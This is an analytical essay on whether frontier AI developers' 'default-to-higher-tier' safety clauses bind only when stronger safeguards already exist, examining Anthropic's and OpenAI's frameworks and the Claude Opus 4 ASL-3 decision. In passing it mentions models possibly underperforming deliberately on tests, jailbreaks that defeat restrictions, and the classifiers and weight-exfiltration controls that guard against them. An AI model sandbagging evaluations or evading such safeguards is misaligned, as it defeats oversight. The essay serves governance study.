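# Do default-to-higher-tier clauses bind only when the higher-tier safeguards are already built?

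## What a default-to-higher-tier clause says

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models grow more dangerous. Under some of these frameworks, a developer that cannot show that a model falls below the danger threshold must treat the model as if it had crossed it. Does that rule ever make a developer do something burdensome, or do developers accept it only when they have already built the stronger safeguards?

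Critics of the frameworks suspect that default-to-higher-tier clauses bind only when the higher-tier safeguards are already built. We can test this against seven cases from 2025 and 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the cases are hard to follow without some vocabulary.

The frameworks pair capability thresholds with tiers. A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A tier is the level of safeguards required at that threshold. For the weapons threshold, it might consist of filters that block dangerous answers and computer security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights (the file of numbers that anyone with the right hardware can run as a working copy). Anthropic, which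 makes the Claude models, numbers its tiers ASL-2, ASL-3 and ASL-4, for AI Safety Level. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, attaches its tiers to two capability levels, High and Critical.

A developer rules out a threshold by showing, with adequate evidence, that a model is below it, and rules it in by showing that the model has crossed it. Many models fit neither description. Suppose a developer gives a new model a written exam on laboratory virology. Last year's model failed the exam, which was decent evidence that it could not guide a novice through the work. The new model passes, so the developer no longer has that evidence and can't rule the threshold out. It can't rule the threshold in either, because answering questions is only part of making a weapon and nobody has watched novices attempt months of bench work with the model's help.

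This asymmetry is common in capability testing. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, OpenAI acknowledged that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not necessarily mean it has.

The tier of the model in the example depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the developer must strengthen safeguards only once it has ruled the capability in, the model stays in the lower tier. Under a default-to-higher-tier clause ("the default"), the model moves to the higher tier. A developer that applies the higher tier without having ruled the capability in makes a precautionary designation, either because a default requires it or because the developer thinks it wise. OpenAI's framework will show why this difference matters.

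Safeguards are ready if the developer has specified, built and tested them by the time it makes the designation. Interim measures are temporary protections that a framework allows while the developer is still building the required ones. A default binds when it makes the developer take a burdensome step it would not otherwise have taken, such as delaying a release, restricting a model or building a safeguard.

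### Anthropic's version of the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on May 14, 2025, and included a default-to-higher-tier clause. The clause lasted until a comprehensive rewrite of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) dates to February 24, 2026.

Each ASL tier in version 2.2 had a Deployment Standard, which covered misuse by people with access to the model, and a Security Standard, which covered theft of the weights. All of Anthropic's models started at ASL-2, which required security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to hold against organized criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, though not against a state program that targeted Anthropic specifically. Meeting that standard was expensive for a company that had not yet done so, since Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or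 related work.

The policy set four thresholds in two domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D).

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards owed |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially strengthen the weapons program of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 deployment and security expected; contents left to a future update |
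| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic has mitigated the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of effective training compute | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case as well |

Despite its number, AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security, not ASL-4. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattack capabilities, but listed them as something to keep assessing until it could specify a threshold and safeguards.

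Testing began with a preliminary assessment to check only whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully tested. A model qualified if it performed as well as its predecessor would have with at least four times the training compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Otherwise, it needed no further testing.

For the rest, Anthropic had to make a positive showing that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold. The showing had to allow for outsiders who might improve the model after release with widely accessible techniques, and it had four parts:

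1. Threat models. Anthropic had to map the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, and argue convincingly that it had left no route with substantial risk untested.
2. Evaluations. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, explain the results, and check that a low score reflected the model's limits and not a flaw in the test.
3. Elicitation, the work of drawing out the best performance a model can give. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to try and fail to get sufficiently useful results, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities.
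4. Forecasts. Anthropic had to estimate, informally, whether more training and better elicitation would change the results before the next full round of tests.

Anthropic needed all four, so a gap in any one meant the showing failed. For the AI R&D thresholds, it could start with a simpler test. If a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, that alone ruled out both thresholds. A model that could do them might still be far from replacing a junior researcher, so Anthropic then had to begin testing for the full threshold.

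Anthropic began placing the burden of proof this way in October 2024. Earlier versions of its policy had relied on tests specified in advance. It switched to an affirmative case because it thought fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before the level of real concern. These reasons are respectable, and the change put the burden of persuasion on the developer, but it also removed a fixed score that outsiders could hold the company to. A model had to be "sufficiently" far below the threshold, and Anthropic conceded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to specify the gap precisely.

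Staff wrote up the evidence in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judged whether the evidence was good enough and also decided whether to deploy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a consultative role, received the decision and the report before the company went ahead.

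If the showing failed, the default required Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if it had not established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic would upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. The policy's glossary likewise defined ASL-3 as the safeguards required when Anthropic cannot certify a model as suitable for ASL-2.

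In footnote 9, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which models would be "not demonstrably close to the Capability Threshold" but the company could not rule out the risk "to our satisfaction". It wrote that it would "choose" to implement the required safeguards during that period. That verb is slightly at odds with the main text, where the upgrade follows automatically from a failed showing, though this may just be loose drafting. But because the standard was the company's own satisfaction, a developer that wanted to avoid the upgrade could do so without breaking the rule, by finding the evidence for the lower tier satisfactory.

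### If the safeguards cannot be put in place at once

On paper, Anthropic's readiness to meet the higher tier had no bearing on the designation. The company was to assess the evidence about capability first, and only then its readiness. For deployment, it had to show, among other things, that testers acting as realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help, and that it would find and fix any breach quickly. If it could not show that it met the higher tier, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling.

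Under Section 6.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures, provided these gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but were faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic might block the model's responses, switch users to a weaker model in one domain, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, it might store them on an isolated network used for nothing else. The company would choose the option that disrupted customers least among those that were safe enough.

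If interim measures fell short, Anthropic would replace a deployed model with one below the threshold until it could meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights. Anthropic thought that either step "should rarely be necessary" because so many interim protections were available.

The last provision concerned models still in training. While a model required ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would not train another of equal or greater capability. It would track any new model's performance during pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and pause if the new model became as capable as the existing one. Training could resume once ASL-3 security was in place and adequate for the new model, even if the deployment safeguards were still missing.

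A developer without ready safeguards would have felt these burdens, and their weight would have depended mostly on the interim measures. Blocking answers on a narrow set of biology questions is a small burden compared with withdrawing a product. But interim measures must provide equal assurance, and a company that cannot yet show that its full safeguards work may also struggle to show that a quick substitute does.

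These provisions were written for ASL-3. The interim measures had to match "the relevant ASL-3 Standard", and the pause ended when ASL-3 security was in place. ASL-4 had no finished standard for interim measures to match. Anthropic had said that the ASL-4 Security Standard would protect against theft by states and had left the rest to a future update, but it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

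The follow-up assessment used the same procedure as the first, which suggests that the default also applied to a model that Anthropic could not clear of CBRN-4. The policy allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the existing thresholds for ASL-2, or if it had ASL-3 safeguards and was far enough below the next thresholds. A model that failed the follow-up met neither condition, so on a strict reading Anthropic was not permitted even to keep the weights. But Anthropic had written no steps for that situation, and it left the interpretation of unintentionally ambiguous text to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

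### OpenAI's framework has no such rule

A month earlier, on April 15, 2025, OpenAI had issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

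The two levels require safeguards at different times. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and suitable security during development. High self-improvement capability requires only the security controls. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same month. In that situation the framework requires a halt to further development, a rule that became important in 2026.

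To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pre-set scores that suggest it may have. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The group relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

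Version 2 does not specify what OpenAI must do if the deep dive is inconclusive. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and commits to "incorporate this uncertainty" into its assessments. It starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. It requires extra protection during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, one suggested response is to assume a conservative upper bound on its ability. These measures are cautious, but none requires OpenAI to treat a model as above a threshold unless it has been shown to be below it.

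"Cannot rule out" is therefore OpenAI's practice, not a requirement of its Preparedness Framework. Consistent with this, OpenAI later reported in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It gave this as an example of the "appropriate safety margins" it builds into its decisions. OpenAI committed to having such margins, but not to applying them in this form every time. It used the same language in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra.

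The difference affects what counts as evidence of selective caution. If Anthropic had kept a doubtful model at the lower tier under version 2.2, it would have had to claim that it had made the four-part showing, and outsiders could have questioned that claim. OpenAI can make a precautionary designation for one model and not for the next without contradicting its framework, so outsiders would have to look for selectiveness in the pattern of its decisions.

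OpenAI also announced on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

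## The claim that ready safeguards decide the outcome, and how to test it

A developer whose model may have crossed a threshold can accept the default, which means paying to run the higher-tier safeguards and waiting for them if they aren't ready. Or it can argue that the model is below the threshold, which means gathering evidence and losing some credibility if outsiders find the argument weak. The critics claim that the developer picks whichever option is less burdensome.

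Suppose, with invented numbers, that arguing against the default costs 10. If the safeguards are ready, accepting the default costs 2, because the filters use some computing power and annoy biologists by blocking their harmless questions. If the safeguards need another six months, accepting it costs 120, nearly all of it from business lost during the delay.

| Safeguards | Cost of arguing | Cost of accepting | Cheaper choice |
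|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 10 | 2 | Accept the higher tier |
| Six months away | 10 | 120 | Argue for the lower tier |

The test results are the same in both rows, but the model ends up in different tiers. A delay much shorter than six months would also change the decision. If the cost of delay rises evenly, at about 20 a month, this developer does better to argue once the safeguards are more than about twelve days away.

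Anthropic has acknowledged that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that he had felt this pressure himself while working on the policy at Anthropic, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

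The claim does not apply to every model. Arguing that a model belongs in the lower tier is easy when it fails simple tests and very hard when the evidence of danger is overwhelming. Readiness decides the outcome only between these extremes, which in this example means when the burden of arguing is above 2 and below 120. Real models have fallen in that range. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review prepared for governments, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in 2025 with stronger safeguards but without definitive evidence that the models had crossed a threshold.

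The figure of 120 also depends on the framework requiring the developer to wait. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks partly on whether they pause development until the required controls exist, and at least one framework scored zero because it mentioned no pause. A developer with no obligation to wait can accept the higher tier with little downside and release the model anyway. Weak interim measures would have much the same effect.

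The default may not bind in either row of the table. A developer that has already built filters might have switched them on without any rule, and a developer that has not built them avoids the default by arguing that it should not apply.

### Who could refuse a weak argument

The unready developer escapes the default because somebody accepts its argument. Suppose a reviewer could reject the argument, and the developer would then have to accept the default. At even odds of rejection, the expected cost of arguing is 10 plus half of 120, or 70, which is still less than the 120 cost of accepting the default immediately. Arguing would be worthwhile unless the chance of rejection exceeded 11 in 12. But the default would bind whenever the reviewer rejected the argument, whereas without a reviewer it never binds on an unready developer that chooses the lower-cost option.

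In early 2025, companies could clear their models with fairly little public justification. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found that developers usually did not explain why their test results indicated safety. OpenAI judged its o3 model to be close to the High threshold in biology but not over it. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the rest, and OpenAI did not explain why these results left it below the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons capabilities, but shared results from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Both companies may have been right, since passing such tests proves little. Stein-Perlman objected that outsiders could not tell, and that nothing held the companies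 to running or interpreting the tests well.

The people within a company who could refuse are the executives and senior staff who would also be held responsible for a six-month delay. Outsiders have had little say. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

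Independent reviewers could do part of the job. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A compliance reviewer could have asked to see Anthropic's four-part showing and reported a gap in it. The same reviewer would have less to check at OpenAI, because the Preparedness Framework contains no default to comply with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader role for outside auditors, who would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims. That access matters because published reports rarely show how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities.

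An auditor who finds a gap needs authority to refuse anything. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of AI vendors and the organizations that deploy their products, accountability requires both the ability to verify and the power to act on the result. Regulators are the obvious candidates to hold that power. Williams and Freund point out that California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all draw on the companies' frameworks.

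A developer could also avoid the argument by rewriting the clause, or by relaxing the higher tier's requirements until existing safeguards meet them. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* made the general objection that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

### At release, beforehand and on the record

The example so far covers only what happens at release, when a clause binds by delaying or restricting a model. A clause can also bind earlier, if the developer builds safeguards because it expects the clause to apply.

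Suppose the developer sees the threshold coming a year ahead and could have the safeguards ready at a cost of 30, plus a running cost of 2. If nobody ever refuses a weak argument, building nothing and arguing later costs only 10, compared with 32 for preparing. Once the chance of refusal passes about 18 percent, building early becomes the better choice. A reviewer who rejects one weak argument in five could therefore get safeguards built, even though the same reviewer would not deter an unready developer from making a weak argument.

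Inside a company, fear of embarrassment may partly substitute for the reviewer. Karnofsky, who helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, hoped they would make companies work hard to avoid falling short of a standard they had publicly tied to safety. He believes this happened with jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic's researchers prioritized a filtering system called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to. It also helped coordinate the many departments that had to run the filters, tune them and handle customer complaints. Karnofsky has an interest in the policy's reputation, but he added that he did not know whether the work had been worth the effort.

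This kind of pressure works only if the developer can reach the target. If no affordable program could finish the safeguards in time, the developer gains little by starting early and still has an incentive to argue.

Finally, a clause can bind by forcing the developer to put a finding in writing, as version 2.2 did whenever Anthropic wanted to keep a model at ASL-2. Such a finding is useful to outsiders because later evidence may prove it wrong. But the default also lets the developer accept the higher tier without deciding the harder question of whether the model belongs there.

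### Leaving the threshold question open

There is a good case for letting a developer skip that decision. In the example, protection costs 2 and an argument costs 10, and a real answer can cost far more than either. In February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its efforts to find out had included a well-resourced randomized controlled trial.

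Better tests may not settle the matter. Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) imagines a study in which AI does help people with tasks in a real laboratory. Some biosecurity experts would be alarmed, but others could still credibly dispute that the AI could teach a layperson to make a bioweapon. The thresholds are also unsettled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives common thresholds for misuse from expected harm, but for biological risk its method still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. A developer that waited for conclusive tests and settled thresholds before adding safeguards would leave the public unprotected until then.

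However, "we cannot rule it out" makes a poor public warning. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have moved others to act. A company that switches on its filters and releases the model on schedule gives no such signal. Karnofsky answers that a company may be unable for a long time to show that the risk is either low or high, and that if it slows down on its own during that time, most people will think it is crying wolf. That is a fair objection to slowing down alone, but a developer should still state what it thinks its tests show.

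Leaving the capability question open also weakens the check on the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts outside scrutiny of methods among the benefits of publishing results. If a developer will apply the higher tier whatever the tests show, it has less reason to improve them, and outsiders have no conclusion to check against later evidence. The neglect may only become visible at the next threshold, because a company that never worked out how much its model helps a novice is poorly prepared to judge whether the successor could help a state.

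The developer can also withdraw a precautionary designation quietly. Because it only declined to rule the danger out, it can announce that it is now more confident, or put the next model in the lower tier without comment. If it had found that the model was dangerous, people would expect it to explain what had changed before it removed the safeguards. Anthropic's four-part showing offered some protection against quiet withdrawal, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent.

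I think leaving the question open is a sensible way to save effort while the safeguards are cheap and cover the risk. It becomes a problem when the next tier is expensive, because the developer must then rely on tests it had little reason to refine when deciding whether to pay for that tier.

### How carmakers earned relief by being unready

American car-emission law is a precedent for rules that require protections nobody has finished building. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls such standards technology-forcing. The regulator sets a limit and deadline that manufacturers can meet only with technology that has worked in trials but is not yet ready for widespread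 commercial use.

Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the standards for one year if, among other conditions, manufacturers had made all good-faith efforts and the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available. Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA rejected them all. Only one test car had met the limits, and none had been driven the required 50,000 miles, but the agency adjusted the manufacturers' data and predicted that they could comply in time.

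The manufacturers sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable. The court also judged that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA could in theory shut the industry down, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and the court thought the agency would "undoubtedly" never use that power.

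The case went back to the EPA, whose *Decision of the Administrator* (April 1973) postponed the standards. The interim limit for carbon monoxide was 15 grams per mile instead of 3.4. By 1975, according to an article in the *Congressional Record*, carmakers had won two delays and the EPA was considering another, although its own research left little doubt that they could meet the standards.

The court noticed that this kind of relief could penalize the company that was furthest ahead. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and if the EPA relaxed the standards at the last minute to a level the slowest company could meet, Ford would have tooled up for a stricter standard than it had to meet. Its cars would also have performed worse, because the emission controls of the time made cars harder to drive. An AI developer that builds safeguards early runs a similar risk if its rivals can successfully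 argue that they shouldn't have to build them.

The law still changed the cars. No new car sold in the United States in 1974 had a catalytic converter, but about 81 percent of 1975 models had oxidizing catalysts, by the National Research Council's figures. The original deadline does not explain all of this change, since the interim limit was itself well under half of what 1974 cars could emit. But the original rule had evidently made manufacturers build catalysts before its due date, even though it did not bind on that date.

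The carmakers had to say openly that they were not ready, to an agency that could refuse them. The EPA subpoenaed test data from companies that had not applied. Lee Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency also carried out technology assessments and held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975. The good-faith requirement mattered too, because in 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls.

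A default-to-higher-tier clause has no such procedure because it officially grants no relief to a developer whose safeguards aren't ready. The developer gets that relief by arguing about the model's capability instead. The record then contains a finding on capability, and nobody has to ask why the safeguards were late.

### Telling readiness from foresight

A developer that foresees a threshold builds its safeguards early, has them ready when the ambiguous model arrives, and accepts the default to the higher tier. Readiness and designation then occur together even if the clause caused both. Similarly, the presence of catalytic converters in American cars in 1975 did not show whether carmakers complied because they already had the technology or adopted it because the rules required them to.

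In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman (August 2025) observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Within about three months, all four had acknowledged that their most powerful models might have such capabilities, and were relying on safeguards instead. Companies would do this if they had delayed the admission until their safeguards were ready, but also if their models had improved and they had prepared for it.

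Release dates can also mislead. A developer might hold back a finished model for two months while engineers complete the filters, then announce both on the same day. The clause would have caused a costly delay that nobody outside the company could see.

Some observations can help distinguish between the explanations. One clear exception would refute the claim that defaults bind *only* when safeguards are ready. In such a case, a developer would accept the higher tier before it had the safeguards, then delay, restrict or stop work despite a serious disadvantage to itself. Defaults might still tend to bind more often when safeguards are ready. Evidence that a developer started building safeguards because of the clause, before it had an ambiguous model to classify, would show that the clause was already binding. The claim would also be weaker if a developer with ready safeguards went to the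 trouble of ruling a threshold out, since accepting the higher tier would usually have been easier.

The best evidence for the claim would be two decisions that the same developer made close together in time, on similarly ambiguous results, where it accepted a tier whose safeguards it had built and argued against one whose safeguards it hadn't. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer changed its standard of proof between the two, for example by dropping a test once a model had passed it, or by requiring proof that a model had crossed the threshold after previously requiring proof that it had not. A precautionary designation made when the safeguards are ready is weak evidence by itself, because both explanations predict it.

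## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic first applied its default-to-higher-tier clause on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under the ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer show that the model was below CBRN-3, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, though it had not found that the model crossed it. Because the safeguards were ready, the release could mean either that the clause had bound Anthropic earlier or that it had become easy to obey, so the months before the release are more informative.

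### Preparing for a model that did not exist yet

Anthropic began building the ASL-3 safeguards well before it had a model whose required tier was in doubt. On October 15, 2024, the day the default took effect, it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 and reported that its teams were already building the deployment safeguards. These were planned in four layers: vetting of customers who wanted looser restrictions, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. Many of the planned security measures were already in place. So the work had started under the 2023 version of the policy, which also had an ASL-3 tier but placed the burden of proof differently.

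In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Opus 4, explains that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but that it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons and Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they might be required, and it expected the first version to need refinement.

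On this account, Anthropic chose the tier before it had final test results for Opus 4. Anthropic described the reverse order in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, writing that the failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities "led to our precautionary decision". Both could be true if the company made a provisional choice in the spring and confirmed it once the results were in. A developer that commits early can no longer argue for the lower tier if the results are ambiguous, which is how a precautionary rule ought to work. But Anthropic wrote this history in May, when early preparation reflected well on it, and outsiders cannot check when it made the decision.

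### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic focused its testing on biology. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks. The policy compares a model's help with what people could do with 2023 tools.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. The control group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53, which Anthropic calls the uplift. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

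Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the threshold out. The scores support that judgment. The Opus 4 group would have reached an uplift of 2.8 with an average score of 70 percent, only seven points above its actual average, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on each group's score. If both averages could be off by that much, the true ratio might be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

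The trial was even less suited to showing that the model had crossed the threshold. Five times the control group's score would have been 125 percent, which is impossible. Anthropic's alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was out of range too if it refers to the gap between the groups' scores, because that gap could be at most 0.75. A written plan is also a weak substitute for an attack, since it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

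The other tests gave mixed results. The table includes Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day under ASL-2.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
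| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Virology questions with images | Match the experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Laboratory research questions | Match humans on all four sets | Approaching on three | Matched or better on three |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Full success for at least one pathogen | None | None |

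In the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 worked as an agent, designing workflows and laboratory protocols over many steps. Anthropic used measures that count a success in any of five attempts. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one task and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded the answers.

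Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so the test could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Epoch AI found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk were no longer informative, because models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but now clearly exceeded them.

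Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. Experts disagreed about how much practical laboratory skill limits an attacker, and the company had funded longer studies of that question. It would have needed an answer to find that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, or to find confidently that it had not. Even so, Anthropic had better evidence than its competitors had published. Of the seven companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

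### Sonnet 4 stays in the lower tier

Sonnet 4 is a useful comparison because Anthropic judged it at the same time, with the same tests and the same safeguards available. Anthropic could have applied the higher tier to both models if ready safeguards had made that the easy choice, but it argued that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

The argument had some support. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was close to the 1.53 that Deloitte's updated rubric gave Sonnet 3.7, and Deloitte's specialists judged the two models similar. But Sonnet 4 scored above 50 percent on both virology tasks, high enough that Anthropic required additional evaluation. Anthropic said of those scores that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That was true but insufficient, because the policy required evidence that a model was safely below the capability threshold. Participants in the planning trial had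 also used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

So having the safeguards ready did not by itself determine the tier. Running them on each additional model also takes resources. Sonnet 4 shows how easily a developer could argue for the lower tier when no outsider could reject the argument. Anthropic probably ranked the two models correctly, but it is less clear whether it made the full four-part showing for Sonnet 4.

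### What Anthropic had built

The main deployment safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor a user's prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

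Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's restrictions across many questions. An attacker would need help with a long series of difficult steps, so an occasional leaked answer matters much less than a method that works every time. Anthropic did not try to stop every harmful reply, and it did not count it as a failure if the model gave the formula for sarin, which anyone can look up.

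By release day Anthropic had also tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, offering rewards through the bug bounty company HackerOne to people who could break them. This and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found remedies for them. It had set up slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and it planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new attack. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

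In its announcement, Anthropic described the classifiers as covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. But according to a footnote in the longer report, they initially covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to others. Older protections, such as training the model to refuse, still applied to the other three kinds.

To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and company devices would run only approved software. The least conventional control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. In a hypothetical case where the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, a thief inside the system would need about 28 hours to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft during that time.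 Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary and hoped eventually to set limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

By Anthropic's account, the safeguards required modest resources. It expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead", and 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had predicted ASL-3 would need. It did not describe any delay to the release. The main expense was months of earlier engineering, and by May 2025 Anthropic could not recover that money by arguing that Opus 4 belonged in the lower tier.

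### Was ASL-3 required or only allowed?

Anthropic's announcement described the decision as both required and allowed by its policy. In the background section, Anthropic wrote that it is "required to implement" stronger safeguards if it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it. The system card lists ASL-3 as the "required" standard for Opus 4, but in the longer report Anthropic explains that it had not determined whether the model required it.

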